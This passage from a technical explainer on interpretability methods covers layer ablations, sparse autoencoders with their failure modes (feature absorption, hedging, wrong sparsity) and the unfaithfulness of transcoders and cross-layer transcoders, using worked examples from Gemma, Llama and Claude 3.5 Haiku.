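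An ablation experiment could test whether some of the work has shifted to the MLP layers. It would compare the sparse model with a control that had the same further training without the penalty, because further training alone could change the MLPs. The researchers already trained a dense Llama model alongside the sparse one for the long-text test, and that pair could be used here. The experimenter would replace each MLP layer's output with its average, measure how much the loss rises, and then do the same for each attention layer. If ablating MLPs raised the loss more in the sparse model than in the control, and ablating attention raised it less, the MLPs would probably have taken over some of the work.

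The attention half of this comparison is harder to interpret because networks compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports such compensation for whole attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it for single heads, with neurons in the final MLP layer doing part of the repair. A small effect from ablating attention could therefore mean that the MLPs normally perform the computation, or that they take it over only after the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that apparent compensation is not always a response to damage, because some parts already oppose each other in the intact model and removing one exposes an influence that was already there.

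Ablating attention and MLP layers together would help reveal backups. If removing one raises the loss by 0.2, removing the other raises it by 0.3 and removing both raises it by 1.1, each was probably compensating when the other was removed. The experimenter should also use the same replacement values in the dense and sparse models. In some of their circuit tests, Draye and colleagues replaced the left-out heads with averages in the dense model and zeros in the sparse one. Zero is a normal output for a head whose gates are mostly closed, but not for a dense head.

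Another option is to freeze the MLP weights while making attention sparse. If attention became just as sparse at the same loss, the result would not depend on changes to the MLP weights, although the frozen MLPs could still process different inputs.

To look for relays, the experimenter could change a name that the last token does not attend to in any layer and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the experimenter could then restore the original hidden state at each token in between, one at a time. If restoring a token's state brings back the original prediction, that token carries information about the name, even though the last token's attention pattern shows no connection to the name.

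## Sparse autoencoders and the features they leave out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a finished model without changing it, whereas making attention sparse produces a new model. An SAE's sparsity penalty can therefore move the model's reliance on features only in the description. Researchers record the model's activations at one layer, often for hundreds of millions of tokens, and train the SAE to reconstruct them.

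### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation vector x into latent activations z, and the decoder turns these back into an approximation of x:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. One row of W_enc determines when a latent is active, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the latent adds. The row and the column can differ, so a latent may add a direction without being active on every input that contains it. Training minimises

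$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\big].$$

Many newer SAEs replace the L1 penalty with a top-k rule, applied either to each token (TopK) or across a batch of tokens (BatchTopK). An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Its width is the total number of latents, usually much larger than the number of dimensions in x. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used SAEs with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model with 2,304 dimensions at each layer.

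### What SAEs have made readable

Bricken and colleagues found latents in a small transformer for features such as DNA sequences and legal terms, and researchers have since trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4. One of the most closely tested features is a simple one, the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that represent this feature. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with lines such as "dog has the first letter:" and examined its activations at the word "dog". The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a large public collection by Google DeepMind.

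For most letters, one or two latents clearly stood out. In an SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 was active on words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. A score of 1 would mean that it was active on every such word and on nothing else. To test whether the model used these latents, the researchers set the latent for the true letter to zero and gave the latent for another letter its usual value. With the best SAEs, the model often changed its answer to the new letter, but the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others.

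No SAE latent classified first letters as well as a linear probe trained on the same activations. The activations contained the first-letter information, but a latent labeled for the correct letter often failed to indicate it.

### Feature absorption

Latent 6510 missed several words, including "short". To see why, suppose feature 0 is "starts with S" and feature 1 is "is the word *short*", so feature 1 occurs only when feature 0 does. Suppose also that the features have perpendicular directions f₀ and f₁, and that these and all decoder directions have length 1. An SAE with two latents can then perfectly reconstruct inputs with feature 0 alone and inputs with both features in two ways.

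| Decoder directions | Activations for an S-word other than "short" | Activations for "short" | L1 for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ and f₁ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| f₀ and (f₀ + f₁)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second arrangement has a lower L1 penalty with no loss of accuracy, much as x₃ did the work of two inputs in the lasso example. It requires the first latent to be inactive on "short". The encoder can arrange this by reading the direction f₀ − f₁, which gives 1 when feature 0 occurs alone and 1 − 1 = 0 when both occur. The "starts with S" latent then has an exception for "short", and the "short" latent supplies the missing S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They prove that the penalty falls steadily as the second latent takes over more of f₀, while the reconstruction stays perfect. (They let decoder directions grow longer, so in their proof the L1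 falls from 2 to 1.)

Penalising the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations doesn't prevent absorption. A small L0 penalty would have kept the true inputs in the lasso example, but in an SAE it also favours absorption, because one active latent replaces two. Absorption appeared just as clearly in a simulation with a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 term.

Their main simulation used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 occurred in 25 percent of inputs and each of the others in 5 percent. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then allowed feature 1 to occur only alongside feature 0, without changing how often it occurred. The latent for feature 0 no longer responded when feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features. The latents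 for the other two features were unaffected.

Real features vary in strength and seldom form a perfect hierarchy, but allowing for this weakened the effect without eliminating it. When the strength of feature 0 varied, its latent activated at 0.22 if both features were at full strength, and at zero if feature 0 fell to 0.75. In another variant, feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5 percent of cases. The latent for feature 0 then activated at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1 when feature 0 occurred alone.

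In Gemma, latent 1085 was active on "short" and its variants. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active as latent 6510, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than ablating any other latent did. After the researchers removed the S component from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using S information that the SAE had encoded in the "short" latent. Throughout these tests, the researchers added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the SAE would not change the output.

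To measure how common this is, they counted words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the first-letter latents were inactive. A word counted as absorbed if another latent partly aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

The paper plots these absorption rates but doesn't give the numbers. They were higher in wider and sparser SAEs and varied greatly between letters. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others trained on Qwen and Llama models. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out cases where the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the missing direction. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position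 where the model answers.

Some specialised latents are harmless. One SAE had separate latents for capital and lowercase L, which a reader could easily find and combine. Absorption is harder to notice because the "starts with S" latent fails to fire where a more specialised latent fires instead, and someone reading its label has no reason to check the specialised latents.

This matters most when someone uses a latent to detect a problem. Chanin and colleagues mention bias and deceptive behaviour as things a reviewer might want to track. A latent labelled "deception" is some evidence of deception when it is active, but when it is inactive, the model may still represent deception through a latent for a particular kind of fraud. Labels based on the strongest activations don't reveal such gaps.

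### Correlated features in a narrow SAE

Absorption gets worse as an SAE gets wider, but narrow SAEs have a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that when an SAE has too few latents to represent each feature separately, it mixes part of a missing feature into the latent for a correlated one.

One of their cases has a single latent and two features. Feature 0 occurs alone in 30 percent of inputs and together with feature 1 in another 10 percent. A latent that points exactly along feature 0 reconstructs the first kind of input perfectly and misses feature 1 in the second, for an average squared error of 0.10. If the latent tilts to include 0.3 of feature 1 for each unit of feature 0, its error rises to 0.08 when feature 0 occurs alone but falls from 1 to 0.45 when both occur. The average drops to 0.07, so training moves the latent toward the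 mixture. This happens because the average squared error is lower when the latent gets both features partly right. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the tilted latent is active on exactly the same inputs.

When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent acquired a negative component of the missing feature. Only a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented mixing, and only when the features were positively correlated but did not form a hierarchy.

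To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. An old latent that had contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature had its own latent. They measured how far the old latents moved along the directions of the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest width they tried. When they added a single latent to another SAE, it came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most was one for "rel", an attribute used in those links.

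When one of these mixed latents is active, a reader can't tell which of its features is present. Making the SAE wider reduces the mixing but increases absorption, so no width avoids both.

### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE can have enough latents and still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, simulated 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and with an L0 of 18, some did but many remained correct.

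When L0 was 5, training favored the wrong features because they gave a lower reconstruction error. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while one built by hand from the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here they would have rejected the correct SAE. In a smaller simulation, the SAE started at the correct answer with L0 set to 1.8, when the true number was 2, and training moved it away from that answer. Correcting L0 partway through training worked if it had started too high but not if it had started too low.

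Most topics don't appear together in real text, so negative correlations between features may cause most of the distortion in latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that also contains a negative component for Harry Potter.

Nobody knows how many features are really active at once in a language model. One suggested warning sign that an SAE is too sparse is greater overlap between its latents' directions, because latents that mix features share components. In one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes that used a few latents also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which suggests that they are too sparse.

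The first-letter experiments complicate this advice. In Gemma Scope, the cleanest first-letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 between 25 and 100, depending on the layer, and the best value differed between letters. This suggests that a single correct L0 may not exist, although the studies used different SAEs and tasks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some of their latents and too low for others.

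Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) make a more dramatic claim about low L0 in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*. They attached SAEs to small image networks and cut the number of active units from 500 to 50, out of 8,192. On dSprites, a set of simple white shapes, 34 percent of the units went dead, meaning that they were almost never active, compared with 63 percent on Shapes3D, a set of coloured scenes. With an L1 penalty, the figures were 42 and 91 percent, and further training revived few or none of the dead units.

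The title claims far more than these experiments can support. The images vary in only five or six properties, so thousands of units may have had nothing to represent, and the image reconstruction error stayed stable. Roy and colleagues also trained the image network along with the SAE in the final stage, so the penalty could change the network as well as the SAE's description of it. Korznikov and colleagues found that only 0.1 percent of latents were dead in their Gemma SAEs, but they counted a latent as dead only if it was active on fewer than one token in a million. Roy and colleagues set the threshold at one input in a thousand.

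### What remains in the reconstruction error

Researchers usually report reconstruction error as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 160 on Gemma. Its explained variance was 0.85, which leaves 15 percent of the variance without a label.

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark called this remainder the "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders in a 2024 paper. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso summarise that paper's findings, the remainder may be nonlinear, in which case adding more latents of the same kind might not capture it.

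An SAE can also miss many features when its reconstruction error is small. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some far more common than others. They gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

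Leaving out a rare feature hardly changes the loss. In this simulation, a feature present on one input in 10,000 accounts for about 0.0005 percent of the variance. A reviewer investigating a rare behaviour may be looking for exactly such a feature.

The result also shows that a correct L0 is not enough. The 50 features in *Sparse but Wrong* were perpendicular, but 3,200 features in 100 dimensions have to overlap. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be harder still because their features are correlated. However, real activations may be easier in one respect, because they have more dimensions and so random directions overlap less. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features disturb the reading of any other by about 0.45. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the typical overlap would be 0.02, and even 160 active features would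 disturb a reading by only about 0.26. The simulation shows that a good reconstruction can miss most features, but its figure of 7 to 9 percent is not an estimate for language models.

### Random models and random latents

Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found interpretable latents even though these models had learned nothing. A likely reason is that the text itself has structure. Even a random network gives the word "short" similar activations each time it appears, so a latent can respond to that word and be given a sensible label. The label may correctly describe the text that activates the latent, but it isn't evidence of anything the model learned to do.

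Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the encoder. Another let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The third fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma.

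| SAE | Explained variance | Recognising a concept from one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The concepts included professions and the sentiment of a text. Guessing would score 0.50. A successful edit, for example, changed the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but left its answer for the language spoken in Paris as French.

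The researchers also had a language model label 200 latents and use the labels to predict which texts activate them. The predictions were 90 percent accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88 percent for the one whose decoder stayed near random values.

They conclude that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, which overstates their results. Their headline figures take the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did best on all of them. Across 30 comparisons in two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at recognising concepts in 21 and at editing in 20. But the differences were often small. A test on which a largely random SAE scores almost full marks is also a weak test of whether the latents are the model's own features.

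The second baseline was also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6. A component that large can easily carry real information, since latent 1085 supplied the S in "short" with an alignment of just 0.12. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a learned component of about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. In both decoder baselines, the encoder could also still learn when each latent should be active, which is what the labels describe. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of latents had labels that were more than 70 percent accurate.

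Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. The criticism applies to average scores on standard benchmarks but not to the ablations of latent 1085, because the ablations test a specific claim about one latent against a known answer.

### Changing the training objective

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address absorption directly. Training adds up the losses of several nested SAEs, the first using only the first few latents and each later one adding more:

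$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m\big(\|x-\hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m\big),$$

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents and S_m their sparsity penalty. In the standard version every β_m is 1. Suppose the smallest SAE contains the "starts with S" latent but not the one for "short". If the first latent is inactive on "short", the small SAE misses both features and has a squared error of 2. If it is active, the error is 1. The general latent now has a reason to respond to every S-word.

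However, nesting increases hedging, because the inner SAEs are narrow. *Feature Hedging* proposes reducing the inner weights β_m so that hedging, which adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, partly cancels absorption, which subtracts it. In a simulation with one general feature and three specific ones, an inner weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs with five nested levels on Gemma, multiplying the weight by a constant at each step inwards. With a constant of about 0.75, these SAEs beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, though not all. They doubt that one setting can balance hedging and absorption for every feature. Nesting does not recover rare features either. In the simulation with 3,200 features, the Matryoshka SAE was among the three that recovered less than a tenth. It found a few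 more features of medium frequency but lost some of the most common.

Another approach is to allow absorption and try to decompose the latents afterwards. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it split a latent for "Einstein" into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A reader could use such a list to find "starts with S" in a latent for "short", but would have to check a list for every specialised latent.

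Description length replaces sparsity with the number of bits needed to transmit the activations through the SAE. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed it in 2024 to choose an SAE's width and L0. Whether it favours absorption depends on the code. With the frequencies from the four-feature simulation, a code that treats latents 0 and 1 separately needs at least 1.10 bits per input to specify which of them are active if each has its own feature, and 1.01 bits if one absorbs the other, so it still favours absorption. A code that also uses the relation between the two latents needs 0.99 bits in both cases, because it must distinguish the same three situations. With that code, this part of the description length favours neither absorption nor the more readable arrangement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also object that the method can only compare SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, and so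 cannot select L0 for a given width.

End-to-end training changes the reconstruction term of the objective. It measures reconstruction error by how much the model's output changes when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, so a rare feature that matters for the output counts for more than its share of the variance. But if the sparsity penalty stays, so does the incentive for absorption, because the absorbing pair of latents reconstructs "short" perfectly and so leaves the output unchanged. Preserving the output is also a weak sign that an SAE has found the right features. When Korznikov and colleagues substituted reconstructions for Gemma's activations, SAEs whose decoders stayed near their random starting values preserved the model's predictions about as well as fully trained SAEs with the traditional L1 penalty.

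## Transcoders that match a layer's output by a different computation

Researchers developed transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers, which requires describing how a layer computes its output as well as what its activations contain. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) explains why SAEs were poorly suited to this. An SAE latent usually corresponds to a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so a circuit through the layer is either too large to follow or mixes up what holds for one input with what holds for all inputs.

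A transcoder replaces these neurons with sparse latents. If latent s writes the direction d_s and a latent t in a later layer reads the direction e_t, the direct effect of s on t is

$$a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t),$$

where a_s is the activation of s. If a latent for "Copenhagen" has an activation of 2 and the product of the directions is 0.5, it adds 1 to the input of a latent for "Denmark". A researcher can follow such effects from latent to latent without studying individual neurons.

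A transcoder can match a layer's outputs through a different computation, just as two programs can sort a list correctly with different algorithms. Olah (2025) calls this a lack of mechanistic faithfulness in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* and admits he had underappreciated the risk. Even if the transcoder's latents all have clear meanings and its error on ordinary text is small, it may behave differently from the layer on unusual inputs. Olah adds that a transcoder can't stray arbitrarily far, because it has to match the layer's real output after a single nonlinear step.

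### Tracing circuits with cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to trace how two language models produce particular answers. One was an 18-layer research model and the other was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. An ordinary, or per-layer, transcoder writes only to the output of the layer it reads from. In their cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

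$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k\le \ell} D_{k\to \ell}\, a_k.$$

Here ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of layer ℓ, a_k holds the activations of the latents that read at layer k, and D_{k→ℓ} holds the directions they write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|d_i\|\,a_i\big),$$

where d_i joins all the directions that latent i writes into one long vector and c is a constant. The tanh function rises steadily near zero and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting active latents.

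Cross-layer transcoders write to several layers because models often repeat the same information from layer to layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to latents in the first layer. For a prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

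The result is an attribution graph, which shows the latents active on one prompt and how much each contributes to the others and to the answer. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one set of paths estimates the size of the total and another works out its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. They caution against reading too much into the exact number. 98 would fit a last digit computed from 9 + 9, but suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would give.

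To make the effects between latents add up, the researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed. They also add the transcoder's reconstruction error back at every layer. The corrected version reproduces the model's output exactly on the prompt in question, but it would do so however poor the transcoder was. Without these corrections, their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model about half the time. (They ran this test on tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.)

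The errors appear in the graph as nodes that influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a path cannot be traced back past them. In one example, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what triggered the refusal. The graph also misses some of the computation because the attention patterns are fixed. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but did not show how the model knew that B was correct.

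Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly by ablating latents in the original model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Some of this agreement is expected from how the graphs are built. If a graph shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will almost inevitably reduce B, because the direct effect in the graph comes from the same weights that the experiment uses. Only the effect on C really tests the graph. When the researchers perturbed the model and its substitute in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

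### A latent for one repeated input

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can learn a computation that the layer does not perform. The layer returns the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each coordinate of the training inputs is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs finds the two neurons for each coordinate. Olah then adds many copies of one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), to the data. Even when p makes up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learns a latent for it, which he calls a "datapoint feature". The latents for the first three coordinates also change so that they stay inactive on p.

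A simple latent of this kind adds p · ReLU(p·x − 2) to the output. For the input p, p·x is 3, so the latent's activation is 1 and the output is (1, 1, 1, 0, …), which is correct. If the first coordinate drops to 0.9, the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …), but the latent alone returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …), because its single activation scales the whole pattern.

The latent saves penalty because it does the work of three. Suppose the penalty is λ for each active latent and p makes up a fraction r of the data. Replacing three active latents with one on every copy of p saves 2λr on average, at the price of some error on inputs close to p. If p is rare, r is almost zero and there is little to gain. If the penalty is zero, using fewer latents gains nothing. This fits Olah's experiments, in which the amount of memorisation depended on the product of repetition and sparsity pressure. (Feature absorption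 reduces the penalty in a similar way, but there the latents misdescribe what the activations contain.)

A latent for a single input can be correct. Language models probably memorise some text, and a faithful transcoder should then have latents for it. The latent for p is wrong only because the layer processes p like any other input.

Olah proposes to detect and correct this with the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input. For the first three coordinates at p, the Jacobians of the layer and of the simple latent above are

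$$J_{\text{layer}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, each depends on all three. Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss, which here would be 6. Calculating full Jacobians for a language model would be very expensive, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector v and compares the results:

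$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{layer}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v\|^2.$$

This is proportional to the full difference when averaged over many random vectors. In the toy model, it removed the latent for p, but the latents for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted.

A transcoder can partly get around the new term by learning latents with large weights, which affect the Jacobian strongly, and large negative biases, which keep their activations small and so incur little L1 penalty. The tanh penalty discourages this because it is closer to a count of active latents. Matching the Jacobian exactly may not be desirable, though. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, activating it slightly changes the layer's response to those things, and the transcoder would have to reproduce these side effects. Olah asks readers to treat all of this like an early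 result shared at a lab meeting.

### Jacobians of real transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two tables are identical apart from scale. The two tables above would score 0.58. A transcoder of one of Gemma's later layers scored about 0.3. Most of this similarity came from latents that closely matched a single neuron in both the direction they read and the direction they wrote. Those latents alone scored about 0.3, while all the others together scored about 0.05.

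Superposition could explain why the total is below 1, as Olah expected. But it does not easily explain the score of 0.05, because the other latents are meant to recover features that are spread over several neurons. These latents also depend more on the random starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in those weights, with about a million latents each. Only about 22,000 latents had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those also matched a neuron.

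Many of the remaining latents are easy to label. The researchers looked for units that respond to specific two-word phrases. For 76 percent of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. A label such as "responds to this phrase" can therefore be accurate even if the layer has no corresponding step. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features. Their measure covers only small changes to the input, so these latents might still predict the effects of larger ones.

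The evidence is stronger for the latents that match neurons. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and the transcoder latents corresponding to those neurons were the only ones that strongly affected addition. Ablating their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

### Skipping a step

A cross-layer transcoder has an additional way of being unfaithful, because a latent in an early layer can write the result of a computation that the model performs later. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this on a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

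$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

A cross-layer transcoder with up to 32 latents per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any latent in the second layer. Eight first-layer latents produced all the outputs. Four of them activated on the four inputs for which the whole expression is true and wrote every result directly, including i. The other four activated when one of the XORs is false. The transcoder had become a lookup table, and its graph shows the inputs producing i in one step. Per-layer transcoders were just as accurate, but their second-layer latents take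 e, f, g and h as inputs, as the real neuron does.

Sparsity constraints encourage skipping the second layer because they add little or no penalty for writing to another layer. Under a top-k rule, an active latent counts as one no matter how many layers it writes to. The tanh penalty does depend on the size of what a latent writes, but it treats the directions for all layers as one long vector. If a latent with an activation of 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, or 1.41. With c = 1, the penalty is λ tanh(1.41) = 0.89λ, compared with 2λ tanh(1) = 1.52λ for two separate latents that each write to one layer. The difference grows with more layers, since the combined length for N layers is only √N.

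In an online discussion of the study, one reader asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the network disagree, because that reader judged faithfulness by behaviour on new inputs. Such an input is easy to find for a simplified one-step version of the transcoder. The latent ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Adding three similar latents for the other true cases gives i correctly for all 16. But for the input a = 1.5, b = −1.5, c = 1, d = 1, the real network has e = 2 and i = 1, while all four one-step latents are 0.

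The researchers agreed that a faithful substitute should behave similarly on new inputs, but argued that similar behavior would not be enough, as the earlier example of two ways to multiply shows. The reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Another reader asked whether it matters that the transcoder skips a step, since a single layer can compute the whole expression. The researchers answered that a transcoder is supposed to show how the network solved the task, and the network used two steps.

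Because the transcoder skips a step, its graph can wrongly predict the effect of intervening on the network, even on the original 16 inputs. Suppose a and c are true and b and d are false, so that e and g are 1. Setting e to 0 changes i from 1 to 0, but the transcoder's graph shows no path from e to i, so a reader would expect i to stay at 1. This matters to anyone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing an intermediate step.

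### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

A lookup table is practical for 16 inputs but not for every sentence a language model might read, so the toy network does not show how often real transcoders skip steps. Lange and colleagues therefore looked for signs of skipping in two language models. When they trained both types of transcoder the same way on GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers across layers.

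A test on Gemma 2 2B used existing transcoders to measure how much each layer contributed to the model's most likely next word. The contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers with per-layer transcoders, but almost all came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder. Both results fit the theory, but they also fit what cross-layer transcoders are meant to do, which is replace a long chain of similar latents with one early latent. The transcoders also came from different projects, so the difference in design may not be the only cause.

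A more specific case is the MIT License, a standard text that permits people to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" software. Gemma has evidently memorised it and predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer transcoders suggest that two mechanisms combine to produce this prediction. One group of latents favours forms of "sell", and another is active in lists of present-tense verbs and favours more such verbs. On this account, Gemma applies a general grammatical pattern and adds a memorised correction.

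The researchers tested the second group outside the licence. It activated at the expected places in 11 of 20 new texts that listed present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control texts. Suppressing the group changed Gemma's prediction from "sell" to "selling". In a licence the researchers had invented, the same intervention favoured words such as "publishing" and "printing".

They found no counterpart to this group in the cross-layer transcoder. Its latents for "sell" connect mainly to latents in the first two layers, most of which respond to particular words or are active all the time. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that Gemma simply looks up the memorised text. The two accounts lead to different predictions of how Gemma would continue a slightly altered licence.

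Nobody knows which account is right, because there is no ground truth for how Gemma computes the answer. The model may use a lookup table, in which case the intermediate step is an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. Intervening on the verb latents can change Gemma's predictions, which is some evidence for the per-layer account but doesn't prove that Gemma normally uses the latents this way. A commenter objected that the cross-layer transcoder might just have missed one feature in one case. The researchers replied that their theory predicts such omissions and that they were working on more cases.

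Shabalin and Piotrowski report related evidence from two other cross-layer transcoders. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They tentatively take this to mean that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a latent that correctly combined the work of neurons in several layers might not resemble any one of them either.

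Lange and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by separately penalising the length of what a latent writes to each layer, so that the penalty for writing to N layers is about N instead of √N. Another option is to let latents write only to a few neighbouring layers. They had not tested either. A commenter who had tried separate penalties on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were distributed across the layers. Until a better objective exists, one can check a suspected skip by blocking information from passing between the two layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only repeats what the earlier one found, and fail if the later layer uses that result to compute something new.

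### Features that seem to belong to one model

Sparsity penalties can also mislead researchers who compare two models. A crosscoder sparsely describes the activations of both models at once. Each latent has one activation but a separate direction for each model. Researchers have used crosscoders to study what a base model, which only continues text, learns when developers train it to answer users in a chat. If a latent's direction for the base model has length zero, the latent appears to represent a feature that chat training introduced.

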